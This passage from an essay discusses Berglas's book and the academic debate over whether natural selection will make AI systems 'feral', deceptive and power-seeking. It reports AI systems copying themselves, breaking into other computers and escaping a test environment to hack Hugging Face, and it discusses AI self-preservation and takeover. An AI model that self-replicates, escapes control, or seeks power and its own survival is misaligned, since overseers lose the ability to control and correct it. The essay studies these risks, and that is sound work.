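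One extract raises a difficulty for the super goal. When an AI rewrites its own program, the old version stops running, so self-improvement looks like suicide. Berglas answers that natural selection preserves what an organism passes on, as with salmon that die soon after breeding. On this view, a line of related programs survives. But "to exist" could mean either refusing the rewrite to preserve itself or accepting it for the sake of its successors. In the comments, Berglas said that an AI would want its line of code to survive, and then added, "Whatever 'itself' really means".

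The book also predicts that intelligent machines will develop through a series of increasingly capable tools that people use in the real world along the way. This has turned out to be a better forecast than the one in the 2008 essay, which expected a small team of programmers to make a sudden leap. AI companies have released one generation of models after another, and more than a billion people now use them. Berglas planned to reuse the tax office comparison to discuss the effects of such tools on society.

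The shop listings contain no biography of Berglas and no reviews. The LessWrong comments are the fullest documented response to the book's central idea. Neither the publisher's description nor the extracts mention the hardware limit. A note at the top of the 2012 draft says that the book's website has replaced the draft, but this does not show whether Berglas had given up the proposal.

### Domesticated and feral AI

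Researchers have since debated much the same idea in academic journals, though there is no evidence that they drew on Berglas. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more descendants because of their traits, and descendants inherit those traits. Companies build many different AIs, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments towards the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to deceive and seek power. Berglas had already written that AI applications compete for funding, and that usefulness is only one reason some of them win.

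The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. In their view, a population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and its traits then depend on what people want. Animals that escape and choose their own mates "go feral", and blind selection takes over again. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with copies of itself.

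Domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with the philosophers and identifies a milder danger, that AIs may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs because companies select them for pleasing their users. Competition also does not always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate the industry. They concede that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand modern AI.

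Berglas's story about paper clips begins after people have lost control, so it describes feral AI, which Boudry and Friederich agree would be a grave danger. They disagree with Berglas about AIs that improve themselves. Berglas expects natural selection to shape such AIs, while Boudry and Friederich expect them to plan their own development, leaving even less to blind selection. This is a good reply if there is one AI, or a few that cooperate. It is weaker if there are many rivals, since competition drives many companies out of business even though they plan carefully too.

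The debate revived in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The three think AI is moving towards the second. They object to the comparison with farm animals mainly because farmers select for traits unrelated to control, such as the taste of milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. They argue that people control animals only because people are more intelligent.

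In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and the worry is about AIs that write code and use the internet. He does accept another of their warnings, that any imperfect attempt to wipe out feral AIs would favour those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In a footnote he admits that early humans were an exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction. That is the closest precedent for a contest with something much more intelligent. He answers that feral AIs would also have to compete with domesticated ones.

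Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. They also argue that people can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They conclude that when the stakes include the collapse of society, governments should act before the danger is certain.

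In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that too much caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels. He maintains that today's AIs have only the narrow goals that people give them, with no stake in their own survival. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing AIs that can replicate themselves. One reader objected that OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that control can fail, but for natural selection to follow, the escaped AIs would also have to multiply, vary and pass on their differences for many generations before anyone removed them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how close a system is to meeting such conditions.

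Two mathematical papers from 2026 test the inference that selection leads to selfishness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* points out that, at least at first, people will decide which AIs receive computing power, and therefore which AI lineages grow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that selection can favour AIs that help people part of the time, even though helping slows their immediate reproduction, because the help makes people better able to support AI.

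Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AIs which ignore people double in a good period but shrink to a tenth of their number in a bad one. Other AIs spend some effort helping people, who keep them running in bad periods. These AIs grow by 80% in a good period and shrink by 20% in a bad one. After one period of each, the AIs that ignore people are down to a fifth of their original number (2 × 0.1), while the helpful ones have grown by 44% (1.8 × 0.8). Work that looks wasteful in Berglas's example can therefore protect AIs against bad periods. This holds only while AIs need people to supply their chips and electricity, and under some conditions in the model, selection favours no help at all.
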